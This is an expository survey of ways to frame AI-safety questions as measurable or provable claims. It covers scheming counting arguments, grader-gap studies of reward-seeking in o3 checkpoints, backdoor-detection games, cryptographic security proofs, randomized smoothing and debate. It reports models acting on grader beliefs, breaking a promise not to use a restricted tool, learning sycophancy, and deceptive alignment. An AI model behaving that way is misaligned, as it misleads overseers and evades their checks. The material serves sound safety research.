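A toy example shows how much a network's chance of learning a rule depends on the relative likelihood of the functions that fit its training data. Suppose a network must learn to answer with the first digit of a three-digit binary number, and training covers four of the eight possible inputs. Sixteen functions give the right answer on those four, and only one of them is also right on the other four. If all sixteen are equally likely, the network has a 6% chance of learning the rule. Now suppose that, among the same sixteen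 functions, each exception to the rule makes a function ten times less likely, perhaps because exceptions are harder to encode. The correct function has weight 1, and the four functions with one exception have weight 0.1 each. The weights of all sixteen add up to 1.4641, so the network has a 68% chance of learning the rule.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this kind of objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both, so a plain count would predict that neural networks hardly ever generalise, yet they often generalise well. Belrose and Pope concluded that scheming is very unlikely to emerge spontaneously, with a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less. Defenders of the counting argument have replied that it should count settings of the network's parameters, or count programs and weight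 simpler ones more heavily. Such a measure can predict that networks generalise and may still favour schemers. Carlsmith preferred a looser version, in which there are so many possible kinds of schemer that scheming deserves serious weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

One measure is correct by definition because it gives each set of networks the probability that a fixed training process ends in that set. But the probability it gives to schemers is what people wanted to know in the first place. Using any other measure requires assuming that training behaves roughly as that measure predicts. No theorem proves this assumption for the training of large language models, so it would need support from experiments.

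Some existing work suggests that the premise would have to account for the path training takes. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes rich-get-richer effects, in which reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that rewards good outputs, can amplify a behaviour just because the model began with more of it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows an agent looking for cheese in a small grid, where the cheese is often in the top-left corner. The agent first learned to wander up and left, then to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and only later to go straight to the cheese. If training had stopped at the second stage, the agent would have had a goal that nobody intended, no matter how many better goals the training data allowed.

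Carlsmith's probability is about 250 times Belrose and Pope's. Part of the difference comes from the conditions he attached, but most of it comes from disagreement about what training tends to produce. A theorem prover can't help until they agree on a measure, and by then they would have settled most of the argument.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Researchers can look for a related property in existing models. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its grader (whatever scores its outputs) rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late training checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

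Examples like this are hard to turn into a measurement, because a model may act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them, or may distrust what a prompt tells it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs through further training. They wrote synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks in which graders of AI-written code reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while another authority prefers for-loops. This authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed.

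They then compared how often the two copies wrote comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the grader prefers loops.

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. Using two copies rules out some uninteresting explanations. Both copies read about comprehensions and loops, so a model that used comprehensions more often merely because it had read about them would do so in both copies. A model that served the user or the developer would produce a negative gap, because that party always wants the opposite of what the grader wants.

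Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several checkpoints from one capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gaps stayed near zero when they set two authorities other than the grader against each other, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

A second experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without the tool. According to Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the abstract of the same study, the checkpoints broke the promise at these rates:

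| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when the documents said honesty would be advantageous. Someone who tested it only under those conditions would have thought training had improved it.

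The method also gave sensible results on models whose leanings were known. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat its grader had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which authority each model had been trained to flatter. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, moved much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned cheating less thoroughly.

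This is good evidence that RL made o3 more of a reward-seeker, but weaker evidence about scheming. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and only some models of the second kind would be schemers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who find reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously some similar motivations that carry different risks. A large grader gap does not distinguish between these motivations.

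The figures also describe a model from 2025. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that Apollo now puts less emphasis on testing current models for scheming, because such tests cannot show what the next generation will do, and wants to study how trends in training shape behaviour instead. A trend across checkpoints is more useful for that purpose than a single score, but extending it to a new model assumes that the new model's training resembles the old one's in the ways that matter.

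### Why traits spread during training

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced trait selection decomposition, a framework for describing the training pressures that make some traits of a model more common. The framework quantifies these pressures so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The paper reports tests of it on several RL setups. Mathematics can show how a given pressure would change a trait, but how far the trait spreads in a lab's training run depends on things that someone has to measure, such as how common the trait was at the start and how closely it correlates with reward.

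A simpler derivation from a separate group shows exactly where the mathematics stops. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give every prompt and response a score s for some trait, such as 1 if the response is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't. The trait level T is the average score. One training update multiplies the probability of each response by some factor ω, which averages 1. The new trait level is the average of ω × s, so

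change in T = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

The change in the trait level is therefore the covariance between having the trait and becoming more likely. Suppose 20% of responses are sycophantic and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the trait level rises from 20% to 30%. This formula is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. It needs a second term if a response's score s can change during the update, as it can when s measures activity inside the network.

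Lean could easily check this derivation, which applies to every future model trained by such updates. But ω compares the model before and after an update, so nobody can calculate the covariance until the update has happened. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism and say that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the model changes.

In their main experiment, they trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each prompt also included a hint from the user. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, it learned to ignore them. The sum of the covariances matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.033. The reward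 did not depend on agreement with the user, so someone who read only the reward function would not have expected a sycophantic model.

Researchers add assumptions to get from accounting to prediction. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Both approaches can improve with practice, and practice in one environment carries over to similar ones. In simulations, training on more environments leads to more reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as skills specific to one environment. This result is close to a conditional theorem with empirical premises. The post describes several other assumptions as unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task without reasoning about reward doesn't help on attempts that involve such reasoning.

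A commenter wanted the post's model to include the effort of learning a skill. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on skills that an AI needs anyway, learning to think about reward as well would be wasted effort. The post proposes to settle such points by building small language models in which researchers can set the advantage and measure how much carries over. Until they do, the prediction about varied training is a reasonable hypothesis supported by a mathematical argument.

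### ARC's results about random networks

ARC has found another way to prove things before a network exists, by stating them about random weights. Its matching sampling principle concerns estimates of a network's average behaviour. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. According to ARC, for every architecture (the network's layout, which developers choose before training) and every degree of precision, there is a "mechanistic" estimator that works from the weights and does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights.

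Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved a case of this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of network in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each layer has n neurons, and the inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution. To estimate the average output with a typical error of about ε, sampling needs around 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² steps, so sampling takes about n²/ε² steps in total.

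The alternative is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from normal. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's.

A neuron might add 3 times one input to 4 times another, where both inputs have average 0 and variance 1, and then square the result. The sum has variance 9 + 16 = 25, so the average of its square is exactly 25. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 3.5. In a deeper network the squared values are no longer normally distributed, so the algorithm has to track higher cumulants and ignore those above some order. Tracking more of them takes longer but gives a better estimate.

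Wu and colleagues proved that the basic algorithm matches sampling up to constant factors, and that a refined version takes only about n/ε² steps when ε is at most about 1/n. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, that is a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constants. The proofs assume a fixed number of layers and neurons that compute polynomials. In experiments on networks of more ordinary neurons, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew for rare events, which matters because sampling needs about a billion runs to produce a one-in-a-billion failure once.

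Winer admits that "mechanistic" has no definition, so only some of these results can stand alone as formal statements. Without the word, the claim that some estimator matches sampling is trivial, because sampling matches itself, but the claim that some estimator is n times faster than sampling still has content. A case of the principle is therefore better suited to a theorem prover if it requires an estimator that beats sampling by a stated amount. ARC has also set up a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs.

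The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, because it assumes that every weight is independent and random, whereas training adjusts the weights together until they do something useful. The guarantee is also an average over all random networks. Random weights would almost never form a circuit that produces a disastrous output in response to a secret phrase, so an estimator could miss every such circuit and still have a low average error. Training could produce one, and this is the sort of circuit people most want to find.

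ARC hopes to watch training, record each structure as it forms and give these records to the estimator as "advice". Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If the same could happen to a network, studying only its final weights might be hopeless. The plan relies on what ARC calls the No-Coincidence Principle, that surprising behaviour always has a structural explanation. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

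### Asking about future systems in an answerable form

A question such as "will training produce a reward-seeker?" can become a forecast. For example, will any developer report by the end of 2027 that a model released that year has a grader gap above 50 points on the broken-promises test? A computer cannot prove the answer now, but people can give probabilities and score them later. A common rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% would score 0.56 if the event happened and 0.06 if it didn't, while a forecast of 0.1% would score almost exactly 1 or 0. People cannot score Carlsmith and his critics this way until they agree on a test for schemers. A forecast about reported results also depends on whether developers run the test and publish what they find.

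Researchers can also restate the question as one about a measurable pattern, such as how the grader gap changes with the amount of RL. One run of o3 provides initial evidence, but there would be much better reason to expect a pattern to continue if it held across several companies' models and predicted the gap in a new model before anyone measured it.

Finally, it can become a theorem about every system with some property that people can name and test. Proofs about debate often take this form, with assumptions about what training achieves. The Price equation allows a simple example. By a standard inequality, a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. For a trait that is either present or absent in a response, the second of these is √(T(1 − T)), so

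change in T from one update ≤ σ × √(T(1 − T)),

where σ is the standard deviation of ω, the factor by which the update changes each response's probability. The bound holds for every trait that shows in a response, including traits nobody has thought of or agreed how to define, and for models with any architecture. Developers could estimate σ at each update by comparing the model before and after.

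Suppose σ is 0.05 and a trait appears in 1% of responses. One update can add at most 0.5 percentage points, but these increases can compound, and within 60 such updates the bound would allow the trait to appear in nearly every response. Soubki and colleagues used 100 updates in their small experiment on hints. A developer who wanted a useful guarantee for a longer run would have to make much smaller updates or find another testable premise that limits how strongly the trait correlates with reward.

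## Questions about adversaries nobody can list

Developers cannot anticipate every way people will try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a company's chatbot knows its customers' addresses and must never reveal one to a stranger. A stranger might invent an emergency, ask in a rare language, plant instructions on a web page that the chatbot will read, or bribe an employee for a copy of the database. The claim that no attack works is false as it stands, because the bribe might work, and restricting the claim to a list of attacks would leave some out.

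A formal statement needs an adversary class, a defined set of attackers with specified goals, access and computing power. For example, the class might contain everyone who wants somebody else's address and can only send the chatbot up to 10,000 characters of text. A theorem about this class would cover every such text, including tricks that nobody has thought of. It would not cover attacks that use a web page or a bribe, so anyone relying on the theorem would need other reasons to think those attacks will fail.

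### A security game for signatures

Cryptographers usually define security with a game between an attacker and a referee. A good example is the standard game for digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. (The agents in Biyani and colleagues' main tests could use one to recognise a genuine shutdown request.) It goes like this:

1. The referee generates a secret key and a matching public key, and gives the attacker the public key.
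2. The attacker chooses messages, and the referee signs them with the secret key. The attacker may look at each signature before choosing the next message.
3. The attacker outputs a new message and a signature for it, and wins if the signature passes the public check.

The advantage of an attacker A is its probability of winning:

Adv(A) = Pr[A wins].

A scheme is secure for the numbers t, q and ε if Adv(A) ≤ ε for every program A that takes at most t steps and requests at most q signatures. The limit on steps is necessary because an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one passed. The game also lets the attacker get signatures on any messages it chooses. Few real attackers can do this, but a scheme that is secure against those who can is also secure against attackers with less access.

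Nobody knows how to prove such a statement outright for a practical scheme. For schemes whose keys can grow without limit, a proof that no fast attacker exists would also prove P ≠ NP. Cryptographers therefore assume that no program can solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, within a given number of steps. They then prove that any successful forger could be turned into a program that solves the problem. The result is a conditional theorem that no such forger exists if the hardness assumption is true.

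A scheme can be secure in one security game and fail in another. The designers of HAWK, a candidate for a US signature standard until July 2026, claimed that it had some useful properties beyond resistance to forgery. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted the claim. Several of the games that define these properties let the attacker register a public key it chose, and HAWK's reference software barely checks whether such a key is valid. This problem doesn't arise in the forgery game, because the referee generates the keys.

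### WPA2 and an incomplete model

The WPA2 security protocol protects much of the world's Wi-Fi traffic. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a key, then encrypts data with that key. Researchers published a security proof for this handshake in 2005. Others had proved that the encryption was secure, provided it never used the same number twice with the same key.

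In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could break WPA2 without guessing the password. The attacker made a device reinstall a key it was already using, which reset a counter used in encryption. The counter values then repeated under the same key, and the attacker could decrypt traffic.

The 2005 proof seems to be correct, according to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering. People had examined the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at how they worked together. The theorem about encryption depended on numbers never repeating, which the theorem about the handshake did not establish.

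The first repairs relied on informal arguments. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both their own suggested fix and the one the standards body had adopted. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to contain these attacks. It included features that had seemed irrelevant to security, such as a power-saving sleep mode. Such models usually assume that encryption is perfect, but this one let the attacker exploit repeated numbers. Their software found the known attacks in the unpatched design and proved that certain countermeasures stop both these attacks and a much larger class of others.

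Reproducing known attacks is a good test of any model of an adversary. If the model of an unpatched system does not allow an attack that people have already carried out, a proof about the patched system gives little assurance.

### HAWK and an optimistic assumption

HAWK's designers wanted short, fast signatures that would withstand quantum computers. The scheme disguises a very regular grid of points in many dimensions, and its security depends on how hard it is to see through the disguise. It survived two years of expert review.

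Then a researcher at Anthropic who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography worked on HAWK with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the grid to speed up the search for the secret key. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK, and Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) reported on July 29 that it was no longer a candidate.

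Nobody can use this attack to steal a full-sized HAWK key, because it still requires far more computation than anyone could perform. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that it reduces the number of basic operations needed to find a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the smaller of the two proposed sizes, a factor of about four trillion. Larger keys would restore the old level of security, but HAWK would lose the efficiency that made it attractive. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that they "went one step too far" compared with the methods that are now standard.

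Two hardness assumptions are easy to confuse here. The first is that no program can find HAWK keys in polynomial time, which means roughly that the work grows very quickly as keys get longer. The new attack takes exponential time, so it does not refute this assumption. The second is that finding a key of the smaller size takes about 2¹⁵⁰ operations, which was false. Only the second kind supports a claim about a key of a particular size, and it is easier to refute.

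There had been signs of trouble with HAWK, whose proof of security against forgery assumes that a problem called omSVP is hard. In 2024 researchers found a symmetry that easily solved the original version of omSVP, and the designers changed the definition to exclude this solution. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that knowing another kind of symmetry would speed up the search for keys, but left open whether anyone could find one. In May 2026 a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted NIST, the US standards agency, as calling a fuller understanding of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" a primary challenge. Anyone who relies on a hardness assumption should find out how long people have attacked it and how close they have come to breaking it.

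### The dispute over provable security

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued long before this that proofs of security often mislead people. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), they complained that the style of theoretical mathematics often had limited relevance to cryptography. One problem is that the proofs can be wrong. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a proof for OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption, and Victor Shoup pointed out a gap in it seven years later.

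A correct proof may also be too loose to be useful. Suppose the proof turns any forger into a program that solves a hard problem but takes 2⁴⁰ times as many steps as the forger. If the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the theorem rules out only forgers that take fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, which a laptop can run in minutes. To rule out forgers that take more steps, the designers would have to use bigger keys, and they often decide not to.

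HAWK is an extreme example. *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), the scheme's specification, acknowledges that omSVP can be solved efficiently at the sizes HAWK uses. So the theorem that a forger could solve omSVP, though true, does not rule out a forger at those sizes. Bos and colleagues' confidence in the general design came from the proof, but their confidence in the key sizes, which Claude's attack targeted, came from attempts to break the scheme.

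Many cryptographers disliked the criticism. Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that it felt ridiculous to answer such a claim, and he accused Koblitz and Menezes of misunderstanding theoretical research. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell make a more useful case for proofs in their textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*. A valid proof shows where to look for weaknesses, because an attacker must either exploit a difference between the definition and the real world or break the assumption. WPA2 failed in the first way and HAWK in the second.

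Koblitz and Menezes were right that "provably secure" suggests more than a security theorem establishes, but their examples give more reason to read these theorems carefully than to stop proving them. Proof assistants help with mistaken proofs but not with loose bounds, so anyone who receives a machine-checked security theorem should put in the actual key size and see how many steps an attacker would need.

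### What randomized smoothing guarantees

In machine learning, the most studied adversary makes small changes to an input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, so that a classifier gives a different answer. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed a defence called randomized smoothing. It runs any classifier on many noisy copies of the photograph and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

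Suppose the classifier answers "stop sign" on a fraction p of all possible noisy copies. An attacker changes the photograph by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This shifts the noisy copies too, and the classifier may give a different answer on some of them. How far can the fraction fall?

In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change separates the "stop sign" region from everything else. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.) Only the distance to the boundary then matters, so the problem has one dimension. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Since the region contains a fraction p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the centre. The change brings the centre closer by r, so the fraction becomes

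Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. No change smaller than this can alter the smoothed answer, however the attacker chooses it. The theorem holds for any classifier, including a large neural network that nobody understands.

In practice p is an empirical premise, because developers estimate it by sampling. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, developers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993. Larger radii soon require far more copies. For R = 3 with the same noise, p would have to be about 0.999999999. Establishing that with the same confidence would take about seven billion copies, even if they all got the same answer.

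The guarantee also covers less than people might expect. Take a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with each colour value between 0 and 1. If an attacker spreads a distance of 1.16 evenly over all 150,528 values, each changes by only about 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. Turning a single black pixel white changes the image by a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't imply that the answer is correct either, since a classifier can be wrong about every noisy copy.

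Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few real attackers have to keep their changes small. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A spammer can rewrite a message completely as long as it still sells the product. An attacker who can try many ordinary inputs may only need to find one the system already gets wrong. Small changes make a convenient adversary class because distance can be defined exactly, but a certificate is useful for security only if somebody can explain why the attacker would stay within that distance, and a person trying to misuse a chatbot can write whatever they like.

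Certified accuracy is the share of photographs on which a classifier is both correct and provably stable. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that a smoothed classifier reached 71% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for changes to the image within a radius of 0.5. An annual competition now tests programs that try to verify exact properties of networks, and researchers are starting to formalize broader threats. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) states eight security properties with explicit quantifiers and studies how hard they are to check.

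The difficulty of checking a network depends on the quantifiers in the question. To certify robustness, a verifier must show that every input in some region gets an acceptable answer. To find a backdoor, it must determine whether there is a trigger that works on every input in some set. Wurm proves that this second problem is harder in the worst case, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Even with a device that solved robustness problems instantly, no efficient method could find every backdoor of this kind. Checking gets harder again if the attacker can tamper with the network's weights as well as its inputs. These are worst-case results, and particular networks may be much easier to check.

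### ARC's backdoor game

ARC's game about secret triggers, a narrower version of mechanistic anomaly detection, makes a vague adversary precise without confining it to small changes. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define it for a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
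2. The referee draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

The crucial assumption is that the trigger is random, and that the referee draws it after the attacker chooses f but before the attacker chooses f*. Christiano and colleagues explain the need for it with a class in which every function outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could see the trigger first, he could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a single input, along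 with an input on which it almost always outputs 0, so the defender could only guess which function it was.

Under the actual rules, f's special input is fixed before the referee draws the trigger, so the trigger is almost certainly a different input. The only function in the class that disagrees with f on the trigger is then the one that answers 1 there. A defender who raises the alarm whenever the answer is 1 will therefore almost always win.

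For a defender with unlimited computing time, success depends on how flexible the class F is. Let d be the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. On such a set, an attacker can change only one of the d answers, and the result looks as natural as the original. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and cannot otherwise. The winning method repeatedly predicts the answer from a few samples of the function's behaviour, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the function's real answer differs from the majority.

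Decision trees have a much faster defence. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If f and f* disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. If the leaves are at depths a and b and inputs are drawn uniformly, these inputs make up at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of the total. So if ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, at least one of the leaves is 30 or more steps deep. But if f has 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf that deep in f. The deep leaf almost certainly belongs to f*, so the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf the input reaches.

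Modern neural networks are more like general circuits than small decision trees, and the result for circuits is discouraging. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, under two cryptographic assumptions, one of which is that programs can be thoroughly scrambled. In their proof, an attacker hides the backdoor by scrambling both the original circuit and the backdoored one.

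### When the adversary is the model

Alignment researchers also worry about an adversary that developers create by accident. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only when it detects signs of being in training. The model corresponds to f*, and an input on which it stops cooperating corresponds to the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the analogy is imperfect because the game's trigger is chosen at random, whereas the inputs on which a deceptive model would misbehave depend on its architecture and training data. Random choice made the game winnable, but it is the assumption that alignment researchers have least reason to make. On the other hand, developers can watch all of training, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function. Christiano and colleagues would like versions of the game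 that give the defender this kind of information.

A developer who treats a trained model as the adversary has to specify its goals, access and abilities, including computing power, as with any other attacker. Access is the easiest to specify, since the developer decides what the model can read and which tools it can use. A theorem can avoid specifying goals by covering every possible goal. Abilities are hard to specify because nobody can measure them before the model exists.

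A limit on computation can sometimes replace a measurement of ability. A model that performs 2 × 10¹² operations per token and writes a million tokens performs about 2⁶¹ operations. Even if its training took another 10²⁷ operations, or about 2⁹⁰, and all of it prepared the model to forge signatures, the total would be far below the 2¹²⁸ operations that designers of signature schemes commonly want a forgery to require. If the scheme's hardness assumption is true and the model cannot read the secret key, it has practically no chance of forging a signed shutdown request. This holds however intelligent the model is, because the adversary class contains every program within the limit.

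We can't set a credible limit on an adversary's computing power when asking whether a model can mislead the people who check its work, because nobody has a credible estimate of how many operations it takes to find a persuasive falsehood. Such estimates exist for some mathematical problems because specialists have spent decades trying to solve them, but misleading people is not a problem of that kind.

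Even for signatures, the limit is only as reliable as the evidence for the hardness assumption, and most of that evidence is failed attacks by people. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) argues that too few people have studied even the older problems behind public-key cryptography to be certain that no better attacks exist. HAWK's two years of expert review were poor evidence about what Claude could do, though they were reasonable evidence about human attackers. If the adversary is a model, people relying on the theorem should want to know whether, and how extensively, models at least as capable have been used to attack the assumption.

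## Rewriting a question as a conditional theorem

Nobody can say how many operations it takes to mislead a human checker, but a mathematician can assume a limit and prove what would follow from it. Most of the obstacles in the earlier sections allow a similar step. The result is a conditional theorem of this form:

> For every system S, if E₁(S), …, Eₙ(S) hold, then P(S).

P(S) is the conclusion, such as "S answers at least 95% of these questions correctly". Most of the conditions E₁ to Eₙ are empirical premises, which people check by observing or measuring S. Because the theorem applies to every S, it covers systems that nobody has built yet, and whoever builds one only has to check the premises.

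### Four replacements

Suppose a bank asks whether next year's assistant will be acceptably unlikely to mislead a customer, even if a fraudster plants text on web pages that the assistant reads. This question contains all four obstacles. Each has a standard replacement, but each replacement leaves a residue, the part of the informal question that is still unanswered once the formal version is settled.

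- *A norm becomes a parameter.* "Acceptably unlikely" becomes "with probability at most c", and the theorem covers every c. The residue is the choice of c, which the bank and its customers may dispute.
- *An open-textured concept becomes a sufficient condition.* The bank stipulates that a message does not mislead if it comes from a list of approved sentences. Plenty of harmless messages fail this condition, which makes the assistant less useful but does not weaken the theorem. The residue is whether the condition really is sufficient, since a selection of approved sentences could leave out a fee.
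- *A fact about a future system becomes a measurable property.* The assistant will have a filter, and the probability that any given message is unapproved and still gets past the filter is at most f. The residue is whether the finished assistant has this property.
- *An unknown adversary becomes a stated class.* The class contains everyone who can add up to 2,000 characters to the web pages but cannot alter the filter or the list. The residue is everyone else, such as a dishonest employee.

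The theorem now covers every assistant, every attacker in the class and every c. If a customer receives at most m messages, and m × f is at most c, then the probability of receiving an unapproved message is at most c. With 50 messages and an f of 1 in 100,000, the bound is 1 in 2,000. The proof takes one line, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

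The premise about f is the hard part because it has to hold against every attacker in the class, and testing a sample of attacks cannot establish that. The bank could instead use a filter that compares each message with the list, character by character, and prove that the filter's code passes only exact matches. That proof would replace most of the measuring, but the assistant could then send only messages copied exactly from the list.

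### Three checks on the premises

Lean accepts a valid theorem even if its premises are absurd, so people have to check them separately. The premises must be able to hold together, because contradictory premises imply everything. This is a valid theorem in Lean:

```
theorem no_accidents (accidents : ℕ)
    (h₁ : accidents < 5) (h₂ : 7 < accidents) : accidents = 0 := by
  omega
```

A theorem about numbers that are both below 5 and above 7 is vacuously true, because no such numbers exist. A contradiction among a dozen premises about a neural network would be much harder to spot. The best protection is a second theorem, which proves that some example satisfies all the premises. A toy example will do, but it shouldn't be a degenerate one. In the bank example, an assistant that never sends a message satisfies the premises, but this doesn't show that an assistant that does send messages could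 satisfy them.

The premises also must not restate the conclusion. "If training makes a model honest in every situation, the model will be honest in deployment" is true but useless. No formal test can detect this problem in general, because the premises of any valid theorem together imply its conclusion. A practical test is whether someone could establish each premise without first establishing the conclusion. The counting argument about schemers had this problem with its choice of measure.

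Finally, each empirical premise needs a test that someone could run, with a possible result that would make them reject the premise. "The model's grader gap on the broken-promises task is below 5 points" has such a test, unlike "The model has good values".

### Debate between two AIs

Debate is the most developed attempt to answer an alignment question this way. The question is how people can train a system to give correct answers when they cannot judge the answers themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

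Debate is meant to let the judge decide after understanding only a small part of the argument. Suppose one agent has written a large program and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first agent traces through the function, and the disagreement narrows to a single library call, then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without reading the program. If every claim in an argument rests on ten others and the argument is 20 levels deep, the tree of claims has 10²⁰ endpoints, but a debate follows only one path through it.

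Irving and colleagues made this precise with an analogy to complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. With optimal debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP. In a small experiment, debating agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier. When the classifier saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

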